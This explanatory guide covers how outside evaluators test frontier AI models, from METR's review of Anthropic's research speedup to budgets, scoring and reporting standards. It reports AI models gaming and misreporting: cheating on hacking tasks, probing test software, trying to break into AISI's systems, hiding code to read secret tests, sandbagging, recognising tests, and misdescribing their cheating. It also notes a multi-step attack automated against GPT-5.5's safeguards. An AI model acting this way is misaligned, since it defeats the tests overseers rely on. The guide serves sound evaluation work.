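A company can improve its models faster because it has hired more people, bought more computers or had several good ideas. METR is confident that faster growth in training compute does not explain the change at Anthropic. It thinks factors other than AI probably played a large part in late 2025, but that by October 2026 AI accounted for most of the increase, perhaps 80%.

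This percentage is much weaker than the estimate of 1.9. METR calls it substantially uncertain, and Anthropic's staff disagreed about how much AI was contributing. One researcher said that people used to skip some experiments because each idea took a day or two to program, and they now try far more ideas. Another thought hiring was probably the biggest cause of the speedup.

In informal Slack polls, staff gave a much higher figure, saying on average that the best internal model made them about 12 times faster at their own work. METR treated this as very loose evidence. Even if the figure were accurate, a researcher who can program an experiment 12 times faster may still have to wait for a training run to finish, and many of the extra experiments will produce nothing useful.

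METR also found that AI could not yet make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of training without human help. Researchers described "signs of life" that suggested such contributions might come soon. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR found no obvious bottleneck that would stop progress from accelerating further over the next year.

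### What Anthropic had said in August

The assessment also let METR compare Anthropic's public and private accounts. In the public version of its August risk report, the company estimated the speedup from AI at less than twofold. Benzinga (2026) also reports that Claude was writing a "large majority" of the code for the company's products and systems. Anthropic had lowered its confidence in its conclusion because its most concrete tests had become too easy to measure further improvement.

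The private version was less definite. Its central estimate was just below two, and Anthropic thought this figure more likely to be too high than too low. But Anthropic also wrote that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall".

The public statement matched the private central estimate, so it was not false, but it left out how close that estimate was to two. "Not yet by a factor of 2" could mean 1.2 or the 1.97 that METR calculated from one indicator, and a reader considering the company's thresholds would want to know which.

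It's tempting to set METR's figure of 1.9 beside Anthropic's "not yet 2" and conclude that they measure the same thing. They don't. METR compared the current pace of improvement with an earlier period, while Anthropic's statement compared research with AI and research without it. A rough conversion is possible:

s = r / (1 + (1 − a)(r − 1))

where r is the current pace compared with the earlier one, a is the share of the increase due to AI, and s is how much faster progress is with AI than without it. The bottom line of the fraction is the pace Anthropic would have reached from other causes alone. With METR's figures of r = 1.9 and a = 0.8, s is about 1.6. If r is 3, which METR would not find surprising, s rises to about 2.1.

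By this calculation, METR's central estimates are consistent with Anthropic's public statement, but its higher estimates are not. The formula probably underestimates s, because AI was already giving Anthropic some help in the earlier period. It also assumes that benchmark progress is a reasonable proxy for research speed.

In its companion review of the August report, METR said only that it was plausible that the July models had crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold. After reading the November assessment, Ajeya Cotra, a METR employee who was not speaking for the organisation, wrote that Anthropic appeared to have already crossed its threshold for "dramatic acceleration".

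METR's two reviews of Anthropic's claims about automated research relied on very different evidence. For the February report, METR (2026) relied largely on its own tests and on public experience with the model, much of which readers could assess for themselves. By November, METR had seen far more of what went on inside the company but could show readers less of the evidence that had persuaded it.

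### Redactions, and what readers can check

METR could share its main conclusions about risk freely, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that mattered most to them. The redacted material includes key intermediate measures, estimates of algorithmic progress, and details of bottlenecks and forecasts. METR published a table of the important evidence it could and couldn't discuss, so readers at least know what kinds of evidence are missing.

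Anthropic's stated reason was that the confidential details could help its competitors move faster. Sam McCandlish, the co-founder in charge of its scaling policy, acknowledged that the redactions made METR's work harder to check. Anthropic's reason deserves some weight even from people who worry about the speed of AI progress, since a public guide to faster research might make the race worse. But it is a stronger reason for redacting a new training method than for redacting a summary figure of how fast the company is moving. Outsiders can't tell how much of the redacted text was of each kind without seeing it.

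| METR's finding | What a reader can check | What a reader has to take on trust |
|---|---|---|
| Scores are rising about 1.9 times as fast | Scores of released models, and whether the result survives other assumptions | Scores of unreleased models, which came from Anthropic |
| Growth in training compute does not explain the change | Very little | Internal figures on computing |
| AI accounts for about 80% of the increase | Whether the published reasons are plausible | The redacted evidence, and how METR weighed it |
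| No obvious bottleneck lies ahead | Almost nothing | The redacted analysis and forecasts |

METR wrote that readers had to rely on its judgement "much more than would be ideal". It also disclosed that criticising the redactions might affect its future access. It said that one team member had turned down a job offer from Anthropic during or before the project, and that a colleague without that conflict had reviewed the member's work. Readers worried about METR's other ties to AI companies cannot set those ties aside and judge the evidence alone.

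A UK parliamentary committee asked for the full report, and Anthropic refused. An argument that disclosure would help competitors is weaker here than it is against publication, because committee members could read the report in private without rival developers learning anything from it. The company could still worry about leaks and about setting a precedent, since legislatures in other countries might ask next.

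The journalist Kelsey Piper has proposed that the US Congress subpoena Anthropic, and Mowshowitz supports the idea. Anthropic would need a legal ground to refuse a subpoena, whereas in a voluntary assessment it decides who outside METR sees the evidence.

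## Running the tests and checking that the scores mean what they seem to

After agreeing on access with the developer, the evaluator has to produce a score and work out what conclusions it supports. The steps, in order, are to state the claim, choose the tasks, choose the harness and budget, elicit the model's full ability, score the runs, read the transcripts, correct the scores, and state a bound on what the model can do. Evaluators often have to return to an earlier step, because the first transcripts may show that a task or the harness needs repair.

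### Three claims that need different tests

In its May 2026 playbook, OpenAI distinguishes three claims that a test might support, and recommends a different setup for each.

| Claim | Suitable setup | Common mistake |
|---|---|---|
| The model can do this kind of task | The strongest harness, tools and budget that a capable user might reasonably use | Treating the score from a weak setup as the model's limit |
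| Model A is better than model B | The same tasks, scoring and budget, with one harness or a fixed set chosen in advance | Tuning the harness for only one of the models |
| The safeguards are strong enough | The strongest attack that a defined kind of attacker could mount on a defined budget | Trying simple prompts, then claiming that the safeguards would stop experts |

A setup that suits one claim can be wrong for another. When the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) compares models on short hacking tasks, it stops each attempt at 2.5 million tokens. AISI accepts that this limit understates what the models can do, but without it the newest models pass so many tasks that AISI can't calculate a time horizon for them.

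A fair comparison also needs enough data. According to OpenAI's system card for GPT-5.5, the model solved 66.7% (±15.9 points) of AISI's expert-level hacking tasks on a single attempt, while GPT-5.4 solved 52.4% (±19.2 points). The ranges overlap widely, so these scores alone don't establish that GPT-5.5 is better at hacking.

When testing safeguards, the evaluator has to decide how skilled and patient an attacker to simulate. AISI's experts needed six hours to develop the attack that got past GPT-5.5's cyber safeguards. They then used Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, to build a harness that repeated the attack automatically throughout a long conversation. Testers who spent ten minutes typing prompts by hand might have found nothing, and could then have claimed only that the safeguards resist casual misuse.

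### Choosing the tasks

Nobody can test directly whether a model would cause a disaster, so evaluators have to use tasks that stand in for the harm. They should write down in advance what a pass or a failure would show, because an awkward result is easy to explain away afterwards.

The Last Ones, an AISI cyber range, simulates a 32-step attack on a company network. GPT-5.5 completed it once in ten attempts. AISI concluded that the model might be able to attack small, poorly defended networks by itself once it had a foothold. It did not draw the same conclusion about well-defended companies, because the range has no security staff and little of the defensive software that real networks use.

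A good set of tasks runs from easy to very hard. The easy ones act as a control, because if a model fails something it can certainly do, the harness is probably faulty. Credit for partial progress also helps. *Measuring AI Agents’ Progress on Multi-Step Cyber Attack Scenarios*, an AISI study of seven models, found that the average number of steps completed on one cyber range with 10 million tokens rose from 1.7 for GPT-4o to 9.8 for Claude Opus 4.6, released 18 months later. The best single run completed 22 steps. Pass-or-fail scoring would have given all seven models zero and hidden this trend. Soon afterwards, a version of Claude Mythos Preview completed the whole range.

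### Choosing the harness and the budget

Whether an ability shows up at all can depend on the harness. GPT-5.5 did better on OpenAI's own cyber ranges when the harness used compaction, which replaces the earlier part of a long run with a summary so that the model has room to continue. Testing it without compaction would have made the model look weaker than it is.

OpenAI asks evaluators to run its models at least once in Codex, as a baseline. This is reasonable, because many customers use the models that way. But if an evaluator used only the developer's harness, its flaws would affect the results, so it's better to run a second harness as well and report the higher score.

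The token budget can matter as much as the harness. In the same study of seven models, AISI found that raising the limit from 10 million to 100 million tokens improved performance by up to 59%, and performance was still rising at the highest budget. An attacker could get this improvement without extra skill by paying for more tokens. A 59% improvement on an average of 9.8 steps would bring it to about 15.6, or nearly half the range.

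On AISI's shorter hacking tasks, each doubling of the budget adds roughly the same number of percentage points to the success rate, as AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks* reports. Roughly,

s = a + b × log₂(B)

where s is the success rate, B is the budget in tokens, a is a constant and b is the gain from each doubling. Going from 10 million to 100 million tokens is about 3.3 doublings. If b were 3 percentage points, the tenfold increase would add 10 points, and the next 10 points would take a billion tokens. The pattern can't continue forever, since no success rate exceeds 100%, but an evaluator who stops while the curve is still rising has found only a lower bound.

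AISI's *More compute, more capability* finds that the number of tokens an agent needs rises with the time the task would take a person. No model completed The Last Ones with fewer than 30 million tokens, for instance. A low token limit therefore cuts off the longest tasks first and makes a model's time horizon look shorter. On AISI's hacking tasks, raising the limit from 2.5 million to 50 million tokens increased the leading models' time horizon from about 2 hours to about 14. (AISI measured the horizon at an 80% chance of success, which is stricter than METR's usual 50%.) Newer models also gained more from the larger budget, so the trend across the past year's models was about 60% steeper at 50 million tokens. Evaluators who kept the smaller budget would therefore also have underestimated how fast the models were improving.

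Allowing more tokens raises scores on some tasks but not on others. In *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*, McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026) ran six models on five benchmarks and added AISI's results from two sets of hacking tests. On the five benchmarks they allowed 5 to 30 million tokens per attempt, between ten and a thousand times the usual amount. Scores kept rising well past the usual budgets in mathematics and on command-line tasks, but on HealthBench, a set of medical conversations, every model's score levelled off within its usual budget. AISI suggests that extra tokens help most when a model can check its own work, for example by running a program.

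McFadyen and colleagues also let models submit answers repeatedly, and in half of the runs told them whether each answer was right. Repeated submission raised scores on every benchmark. An evaluator should allow such feedback only where a real user would have it. A hacker usually knows whether a break-in has worked, but a novice trying to grow a virus may not know which of a model's five suggestions is correct. For the novice's task, a test that lets the model guess until it is right would overstate the danger.

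To choose a token budget, AISI and the security firm Irregular recommend looking at the cost per success, which is the total cost of all attempts divided by the number that succeed. At a very low budget hardly any attempts succeed, so each success is expensive. The cost per success falls as the budget grows, then rises again once the extra tokens mostly prolong runs that have already gone wrong. The budget where it is lowest is a good guide to what an attacker with limited money would use. A government that badly wanted to get into a particular network might spend far more, so evaluators should test larger budgets to cover the worst cases. This is often affordable, as AISI's attempts with a 50-million-token limit cost about $10 on average.

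### Elicitation and scoring

METR chooses its harness using practice tasks that don't count towards the score. If it tuned the harness on the scored tasks, it might fit those tasks unusually well and make the model look more capable than it is. The practice tasks should still resemble the scored ones, or the tuning won't help much.

There is no accepted rule for when elicitation is complete. A practical rule is to stop after several serious changes in a row, such as new instructions or a doubled budget, fail to raise the score. If the evaluator runs out of time before then, the result is a lower bound on the system's capability.

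AISI mainly reports a measure known as pass@k, as AISI's *Assuring agent safety evaluations by analysing transcripts* explains. This is the share of tasks that a model solves at least once in k attempts. GPT-5.5's score on the expert hacking tasks was 66.7% for pass@1 and 90.5% for pass@5. If the model had the same two-in-three chance on every task, five attempts would have been enough to solve nearly all of them:

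1 − (1/3)⁵ ≈ 99.6%

The actual score was lower, probably because the model nearly always solves some tasks and rarely or never solves others. Evaluators therefore can't calculate the chance of success over many attempts from the average score on one attempt. They have to run the extra attempts and look at each task separately.

Pass@5 suits harms where an attacker can keep trying unnoticed, and pass@1 suits those where the first failure would set off an alarm.

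### What to look for in the transcripts

A transcript records what the model did during a run, often including its written reasoning. The table lists six problems that can make a score misleading.

| Problem | Effect on the score | Sign that reveals it | Usual correction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reward hacking | Too high | The model passes without doing the expected work | Close the shortcut and run the task again |
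| Refusals | Too low | The model declines, or gives vague answers only to sensitive questions | Use a version without refusals |
| Contamination | Too high | The model knows details that the task hasn't given it, or does much worse on new tasks | Replace the tasks with private ones |
| Broken tasks | Usually too low | All models fail at the same point, or a known correct solution fails | Repair the task and rerun every model |
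| Sandbagging | Too low | The score is below chance, or jumps after very little training | Train the model on correct examples |
| Evaluation awareness | Could go either way | The model's reasoning mentions a test or a grader | Make the test more realistic, and treat good behaviour as weaker evidence |

**Reward hacking.** AISI's *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* reports that every model AISI checked tried to cheat on its hacking tasks at least some of the time. The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat* reports that there were five models and that GPT-5.4 tried to cheat in 14.1% of its runs. Some models searched the internet for solutions. Others attacked computers outside the exercise or probed the testing software for the answer. More capable models didn't consistently cheat more, which suggests that how a company trains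 its models matters too.

Asking the models about the cheating afterwards was not a reliable check. Their answers didn't always acknowledge it, and described it as wrong less than half the time. Their written reasoning often didn't mention it either. AISI therefore uses an automated monitor to look for suspicious runs, and its staff also review transcripts by hand. AISI believes that no undetected cheating has inflated its published results, but it can't be certain, and these checks slow down its evaluations.

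**Refusals.** Claude Opus 4 and GPT-5.4 refused between 35% and 90% of the questions on two biology tests from SecureBio. On the questions they answered, both did better than a pre-release model that SecureBio was testing. Counting every refusal as a wrong answer could have reversed that ranking.

Leaving out the refused questions can make the score misleading. Suppose a model refuses 60 of 100 questions and answers 28 of the other 40 correctly. Its raw score is 28%, and its score on the questions it answered is 70%. But the refused questions may be harder, or they may be the dangerous ones that the evaluator cares about most. Depending on how the model would have done on them, its true score could be anywhere from 28% to 88%. The evaluator could find out by testing a version of the model that doesn't refuse.

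Public benchmarks are the most vulnerable to contamination because their questions and answers can end up in a model's training data. A model with internet access may also find the answers during the test. OpenAI advises evaluators to use private or new tasks and to check whether a model can recite details of a task before solving it.

Private tasks stay private only if the developer can't read them while its model answers. *Piloting the world's first double-blind AI evaluations* (Isaac, Messing and Lum, 2026) describes a Google DeepMind trial that uses cryptographically secure environments to build trust in private benchmarks.

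**Broken tasks** can lower a model's score. A task may have a missing file, an unreliable server or a wrong answer key. It may also be ambiguous, so that a good solution fails for not meeting an unstated requirement. Other broken tasks raise the score, for example when the files given to the model include the finished solution.

A broken task can also provoke other bad behaviour. AISI once misconfigured a hacking task, which made it impossible to solve. The model being tested kept looking for a way to cheat, and eventually wrote and ran code on an outside internet service to try to get into AISI's testing systems. The attempt set off a security alert but did no damage, and it revealed behaviour that AISI might not have seen with a working task.

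### Sandbagging and evaluation awareness

Both sandbagging and evaluation awareness are hard to detect because the evidence may depend on what the model writes down. Apollo Research tested GPT-5.5 for sandbagging in a setup where a high score might lead the developer to remove some of the model's abilities or not to deploy it. GPT-5.5 scored 99.6% even when it had an incentive to score below 50%. Apollo said this was the first OpenAI model it had tested that didn't sandbag on any of these tasks.

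The model's reasoning makes the result less reassuring. Apollo found moderate or strong signs of awareness that this was an alignment test in 52% of the samples that gave the model a reason to sandbag, and in 0% of the comparison samples, which had no such incentive. In some cases the model even called the test a "sandbagging/deception eval".

This could mean that GPT-5.5 has no tendency to sandbag, or that it recognised that it was being tested and behaved well because of it. The gap between 52% and 0% suggests that the incentive made the model recognise the test, so a subtler scenario might have produced a more useful result. Apollo's test still shows that the model doesn't sandbag every time it has an incentive to, but it is much weaker evidence of what the model would do if it believed the incentive was real.

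Evaluation awareness, a model's ability to recognise that it is being tested, casts less doubt on high capability scores than on low ones. Recognising a test doesn't enable a model to do a hard task, so a high score reflects real ability unless the model cheated. But a model that recognises the test could get a low score by holding back.

Counting how often models mention being tested may not help for long, since either a fall or a rise in the count can leave evaluators less sure of their results. GPT-5.6 Sol mentioned being tested less than earlier models. Apollo cautioned that this could mean the model was less aware of being tested or that its awareness was harder for evaluators to see, the news site Forkast reports. GPT-6 Astra then mentioned it much more than GPT-5.6 Sol, and Apollo concluded that this limited what its tests could show, according to Transformer.

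In *Auditing Games for Sandbagging*, the AISI-led study discussed in the section on access, the auditors missed sandbagging models and also raised false alarms. In the first round, they wrongly flagged all three models that were not sandbagging, partly because the other team had given those models odd but harmless habits.

The training that restored the sandbagging models' full performance sometimes also improved models that weren't sandbagging, so a higher score after training doesn't prove that a model was sandbagging. Training on examples from a different task didn't work reliably. The researchers had also deliberately built the sandbagging into their models, and a model that developed it without such intervention might be harder to retrain.

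The false alarms matter less when the goal is to measure capability. If a little training raises the score, the higher score is the better estimate of what the model can do, whatever the reason for the increase. But it would be unfair to accuse the model or its developer of hiding something on that evidence alone.

Another approach comes from the tests that psychologists use to catch people who fake memory problems. Someone who doesn't know the answers to 100 questions with four options each should get about 25 right by guessing. The chance of getting 15 or fewer by luck is about 1%, so a score that low suggests that the person knows the right answers and is avoiding them. *Below-Chance Blindness* (2026) tried this on small language models told to do badly. The models tended to favour certain positions in the list of options rather than avoid the right answers. A model that always picks the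 first option will score about 25% if the right answers are evenly spread, the same score expected from guessing. Evaluators should therefore check which positions a model chooses as well as its total score.

More capable models may be harder to catch sandbagging, or deliberately underperforming on tests. Campus Technology's *OpenAI's Astra Model Reaches Critical Cyber Threshold* (2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra could do this undetected when researchers told it to evade monitoring. OpenAI stresses that the evidence comes largely from tests with such instructions. The result shows that Astra can hide sandbagging, but not that it does so unprompted.

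### How a few runs can halve a time horizon

In METR's evaluation of GPT-5.4, the model's results initially implied a time horizon of about 13 hours. Human reviewers then found that some of its successes came from reward hacking, and the estimate fell to about 6 hours when METR stopped counting those successes.

As the first section explained, a time horizon is the length of task at which a fitted curve gives the model a 50% chance of success. For the human time on most tasks, METR uses the geometric mean of the successful testers' times, which keeps one very slow person from distorting the figure. In outline, the fit chooses the curve's horizon h and steepness β to make the following sum, taken over all the runs, as large as possible:

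Σ w × [y ln(p) + (1 − y) ln(1 − p)]

Here y is 1 for a pass and 0 for a failure, p is the curve's predicted chance of a pass on that task, and w is the weight METR gives the run. The sum drops sharply when the curve gives a low probability to a run's actual result. If a model passes a few very long tasks, the fit therefore has to stretch the curve to make those passes plausible, which lengthens the horizon.

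Suppose that an evaluation has tasks of only two lengths, and a model passes 16 of 20 runs on the two-hour tasks and 9 of 20 on the 16-hour tasks. Reviewers then discover that it cheated in four of its nine passes on the 16-hour tasks. They can treat those four runs in three ways.

| Treatment of the four runs | Passes on 16-hour tasks | Estimated horizon |
|---|---|---|
| Count them as passes | 9 of 20 | 12.3 hours |
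| Leave them out | 5 of 16 | 7.5 hours |
| Count them as failures | 5 of 20 | 6.4 hours |

Four runs out of 40 are enough to halve the horizon. None of the three treatments is clearly right, because a run in which the model cheated doesn't show whether it could have done the task honestly. METR's standard method counts cheating as failure, which may make the estimate too low. If there is time, the evaluator should close the shortcut and run the task again.

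This choice is also why METR could not get a robust measurement of GPT-5.6 Sol. For example, the model hid code in its intermediate submissions to find out what a task's secret tests contained, and it extracted source code that gave the expected answer. METR's standard estimate was about 11 hours, with a 95% confidence interval of 5 to 40 hours. When METR left out the cheating runs, the interval was 13 to 11,400 hours, and the upper end is more than five years of full-time human work.

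That interval is so wide because excluding the cheating runs left no data for several of the most informative long tasks. Even before any runs were excluded, only five of the 228 tasks in METR's suite were 16 hours or longer, according to The Decoder's *GPT-5.6 Sol cheats on software tests more than any model before it*. METR already warns that its measurements above 16 hours are unreliable.

METR still concluded that GPT-5.6 Sol could not fully automate AI research. It relied on the long-term trend in AI capabilities and on other benchmark scores that OpenAI had shared. The conclusion may well have been right, but scores from the developer are less independent than METR's own tests, and a trend can't rule out a sudden jump.

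Estimates of how long a human would take are also uncertain. AISI's first study of The Last Ones estimated that an expert would need 14 hours to complete the range, while its later work puts the figure at about 20. A model that completes the range has done the same thing in either case, but the second estimate makes the task sound more than 40% longer.

### What fifty failures can show

Suppose that a model fails a dangerous task in all 50 of an evaluator's attempts. If its true chance of success on each attempt is p and the attempts are independent, the chance of n failures in a row is (1 − p)ⁿ. To find the highest success rate still compatible with the result at 95% confidence, set this chance to 5% and solve for p:

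p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n

With 50 failures the answer is 5.8%. Dividing 3 by the number of attempts gives 6%, and this shortcut works well unless there are very few attempts.

| Attempts, all failed | Highest success rate still compatible |
|---|---|
| 10 | 26% |
| 50 | 5.8% |
| 100 | 3.0% |
| 300 | 1.0% |

A success rate of a few per cent can be dangerous if an attacker can try again. At a true rate of 2%, the chance of at least one success in 100 attempts is

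1 − 0.98¹⁰⁰ ≈ 87%

A model that succeeds on 2% of attempts would fail all 50 of an evaluator's attempts about 36% of the time. If each attempt cost $10, an attacker would spend $500 on average for each success, which many criminals could afford. Ruling out a 2% success rate at 95% confidence takes about 150 failures in a row, and the evaluator would need even more to rule out the lower rates that matter to an attacker who can make thousands of attempts.

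GPT-5.5's one success in ten attempts at The Last Ones shows how much luck can matter in a short test. That result is compatible with a true success rate from about 0.3% to 45%. If the true rate is 10%, AISI had a 35% chance of seeing no successes, and might then have reported that the model couldn't complete the range.

The calculation also assumes that the attempts are independent, which is often untrue. Fifty attempts might consist of five tries at each of ten tasks. If the model either always passes a task or always fails it, the extra tries add no information. The evaluator then has only ten independent results, and the model could still do up to 26% of tasks of that kind. Attempts that share a faulty harness aren't independent either, because the same fault may cause all of them to fail.

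If a model fails all 50 attempts at a task, using a particular harness and 50 million tokens per attempt, the evaluator can conclude that its success rate in that setup is probably below 6%. To say that the model lacks the ability, the evaluator would also need evidence that stronger elicitation doesn't help, such as a score that stopped rising as the budget grew, or continued failure after fine-tuning.

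After the leading companies promised to give outside evaluators access, Brookings' *In AI evaluation, access is not evidence* (2026) discussed how to make the results useful. METR's work on GPT-5.6 Sol shows that access doesn't guarantee useful results. OpenAI gave METR a version of the model without safeguards, its raw reasoning and a guide to setting up Codex, but METR could not produce a time horizon that it trusted. It needed more long tasks on which the model couldn't cheat, and deeper access to OpenAI would not have supplied them.

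## Reporting what was found and what was withheld

METR got three very different time horizons for GPT-5.6 Sol, depending on how METR treated the model's cheating, and published all three. If it had published only one, readers could not have known how much the result depended on that choice.

### What a report should contain

| Item | What to state | What a reader can't judge without it |
|---|---|---|
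| Claim | The ability tested, the harm it relates to, and the score that would have been a warning | Whether the evaluator explained away an awkward result |
| System | Exact version, tools, harness and active safeguards | Whether the public is getting the same model |
| Access and time | What the developer provided, and for how many working days | Whether the evaluator could have found the ability |
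| Budget | Tokens, attempts and cost | Whether a richer attacker would do better |
| Elicitation | What the evaluator tried, and whether scores were still rising | Whether the score is near the model's limit |
| Validity checks | How many transcripts reviewers read, what they found and how it changed the score | Whether cheating, refusals or broken tasks distorted the result |
| Uncertainty | A range for each main score | Whether a difference is more than luck |
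| Conflicts of interest | Payments, free computing, shares, job talks and close personal ties | How far to trust the evaluator's judgement |
| Gaps | Tests not run, requests refused and passages removed | What the conclusion leaves out |

Much of this list comes from OpenAI's advice to outside evaluators. The rows on uncertainty and conflicts of interest follow the Canadian AI Safety Institute's *What information should AI evaluators share?*, which recommends confidence intervals for almost all evaluations. In its example, a model that answers 83 of 100 questions correctly has a 95% interval of 74% to 89%. Suppose a second model gets 87. Treating the two results as independent, the interval for the difference is

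(0.87 − 0.83) ± 1.96 × √(0.83 × 0.17/100 + 0.87 × 0.13/100) ≈ 0.04 ± 0.10

The second model could therefore be anywhere from 6 points worse to 14 points better. It would take about 600 questions to distinguish a four-point gap from chance. The interval accounts only for chance in which questions the evaluator used, so a weak harness would lower the score without widening the interval.

Reports need to describe elicitation in more detail than a single line about the harness. *Best Practice* (2026), from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, advises evaluators who adjust their setup between runs to record each change, the reason for it and its effect. Readers can then check whether the evaluator stopped while scores were still rising.

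The row on gaps is the hardest to fill in, because an evaluator can't list evidence it doesn't know exists. Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) proposes building public assessments around specific safety claims that outsiders try to verify or falsify. The evaluator can then mark each claim as supported, contradicted or not examined, which shows at least some of the gaps.

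### Rewriting a weak summary

Suppose that a company announces a new model with the sentence "An outside evaluator found no dangerous capability." The evaluator might have spent months testing for every major danger, or asked a few questions about chemistry on one afternoon. An honest version, with invented details, could read:

> Over ten working days in March, we tested whether a near-final version of the model, with refusals removed, could break into small simulated company networks without human help. The model failed on all 20 networks, with five attempts at each and a limit of 50 million tokens per attempt. This is fairly strong evidence that it would fail on most similar networks at that limit, but weak evidence about better-funded attackers, because the model was still making more progress with each increase in tokens. The developer refused our request to fine-tune the model. We did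 not test biological weapons, AI research or networks with active defenders.

The phrase "fairly strong" rests on a calculation that belongs in the body of the report. If the 20 networks are a fair sample of their kind, the highest share that the model could break into within five attempts, at 95% confidence, is

1 − 0.05^(1/20) ≈ 14%

The five attempts at each network count as one result here.

Most people will read only a one-sentence summary, so the evaluator should write that as well as the report. For example: "The model broke into none of 20 small simulated networks in ten days of testing, but it was still improving at the largest budget." A developer could quote only the first half. The contract can prevent this by requiring the developer to use the evaluator's summary in full or not at all.

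### How the published standards differ

The most detailed standard for reporting results is STREAM, which McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues (2025) drew up after consulting 23 experts from government, universities, civil society and AI companies. Its first version, *STREAM (ChemBio)*, applies to benchmark tests of chemical and biological abilities. The criteria fall into six groups: the threat, the design and scoring of the test, elicitation, the model's performance, a human or other baseline, and the interpretation of the results.

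The criteria for interpretation are the most demanding. A report should state what evidence would prove its conclusion wrong, and whether the evaluators wrote this down in advance. It should also give predictions about near-term performance, any notable disagreements, and how much time there was to interpret the results before deployment. If the results arrived the day before launch, they probably had little influence on the decision to deploy.

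STREAM also covers changes to familiar tests. When testing its o3 model, OpenAI replaced the multiple-choice questions in ProtocolQA, a biology benchmark, with open-ended ones to make it harder and more realistic. The change may well have improved the test, but a reader who compared the new score with published scores on the original could have wrongly attributed a lower score to a weaker model.

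| Item | STREAM's summary checklist | OpenAI's list | Canadian minimum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Range or other measure of uncertainty | Yes | Not listed | Yes |
| Comparison with people, or a reason for having none | Yes | Not listed | Not listed |
| Tokens, attempts and cost | Not listed separately | Yes | Not listed separately |
| Checks for reward hacking and sandbagging | Not listed separately | Yes | Not listed |
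| Evidence that would overturn the conclusion | Yes | Not listed | Not listed |
| Evaluator's conflicts of interest | Not listed | Not listed | Yes |

OpenAI wrote its list for long agent tasks, so the list focuses on harnesses and budgets. The international network's guidance covers automated tests that use existing benchmarks. An evaluator who follows it will record a test well, but it leaves agent tasks, attacks on safeguards and the interpretation of results to other documents.

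McCaslin and colleagues stress that STREAM measures the quality of reporting, not of the test. An evaluator could meet every criterion by describing a poor test perfectly. An evaluator owned by the developer could also meet them all, so a separate standard for the evaluator's working conditions is useful.

The AI Evaluator Forum, a network that Transluce founded and chairs, issued such a standard on 4 December 2025, titled *AEF-1: Minimum Operating Conditions for Independent Third Party AI Evaluations* (Transluce, *Governance*). It comes with a checklist and, according to METR's *November 2025 progress report* (2025), covers independence, access and transparency. The Forum lists METR, Transluce and SecureBio as early adopters. METR staff contributed to AEF-1 and STREAM, so some of the people who write these rules work for the organisations that follow them.

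Bak-Coleman (2026) argues in *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2* that AEF-1's rules on conflicts of interest have many gaps. One checklist question is whether evaluation staff "simultaneously work for the system provider or its direct competitors". Someone who left the developer last month, recently finished consulting for it or is discussing a job there can truthfully answer no. The journal *PNAS*, by contrast, counts competing interests from the 48 months before an author submits a paper.

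Two of Bak-Coleman's examples involve METR. One member of its team for the November 2026 assessment of Anthropic had been in talks with the company about a job, but the checklist recorded no simultaneous employment. The checklist failed to disclose the talks, though METR did disclose them elsewhere in the same publication. In the other example, METR credited a former OpenAI employee for work on a report that covered OpenAI, but the report's checklist did not mention the earlier job.

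AEF-1 has another gap. It bars the developer being tested from controlling the evaluator, but Bak-Coleman finds no express ban on control by a competitor. Goodfire, one of OpenAI's embedded assessors, took an investment from Anthropic in 2025. If Anthropic still holds the stake, AEF-1 would require Goodfire to disclose it but would not disqualify Goodfire. There is no public evidence that Anthropic has any control over Goodfire.

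AEF-1 includes a general duty to disclose potential conflicts clearly, and a careful evaluator would read it as covering recent employers and discussions about future jobs. But it lets the person with the conflict decide what to disclose. METR's policy raises a similar problem, since METR promises to disclose conflicts it has not mitigated, and readers may disagree about whether a particular step was enough to mitigate one. Specific questions about the past four years, current job discussions, close family and ties to competitors would fill most of these gaps and add only a few lines.

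### Reasons to withhold, good and bad

A report that reproduces a successful attack on a model's safeguards shows readers how to repeat it, and the test questions for a weapons evaluation may contain dangerous knowledge. Publishing ordinary test questions can also contaminate later tests. The Canadian AI Safety Institute therefore suggests three levels of disclosure: enough for the public to understand the result, more for trusted bodies such as government institutes, and full details of weaknesses for the developer, which has to fix them.

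A report can keep a test secret and still describe how the evaluators made and checked it, with a harmless example. If even this would be risky, McCaslin and colleagues recommend giving the details to an independent body and printing that body's statement in the report. An outside evaluator should also get this statement from someone else, since its own assurance would add nothing to its report.

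Protecting commercial secrets is a weaker reason to withhold information than keeping weapons-related details from spreading, but it is still legitimate. A description of a new training method could save a competitor months of work. A developer that expects its secrets to be published will also show evaluators less, so the report may rest on poorer evidence.

The case against trusting these reasons rests largely on examples from other industries. McCaslin and colleagues point to the drug company Merck, which obscured worrying data about its painkiller Vioxx for five years before withdrawing the drug. In AI, they cite earlier work on developers that publish results only for models with safeguards applied, which can make a model look less dangerous than it is.

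Readers can check whether the company would have removed the same kind of information if it had been flattering. A company that published its model's success rate on a hacking test when the rate was low has a weak case for calling it a trade secret once it rises. The check isn't conclusive, because a high score can be more sensitive than a low one. For example, an account of how a model made a weapon would help an attacker more than an account of how it failed. But that is a reason to remove the method and keep the score, unless the score itself would help an attacker.

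Developers can also leave evidence out of a report without redacting anything. Anthropic's February 2026 report on automated research contained no specific redactions for METR to comment on, but METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* (2026) notes that the report's argument relied substantially on non-public evidence, including internal tests and the staff survey. METR did not review whether excluding that evidence was appropriate.

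### Terms that decide what readers see

The evaluator should have **editorial control**, meaning the final decision on what the report concludes and how it is worded, while the developer gets a chance to correct factual errors. It can be hard to tell a factual correction from an editorial change. For example, a company might propose replacing "the model broke out of its test environment" with "the model used an unintended network path", which may be more precise but also sounds much less alarming. Evaluators can keep a record of such changes and publish the ones that affect the meaning.

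A developer should be allowed to redact a report only for reasons on a short list, like the one in the AI Evaluator Forum's open letter. The contract should require the developer to give a reason for each redaction, and the evaluator should mark where the text was removed. It helps if the evaluator can summarize the removed text there, because even "the company gave us a figure for computing power" is more useful than a blank.

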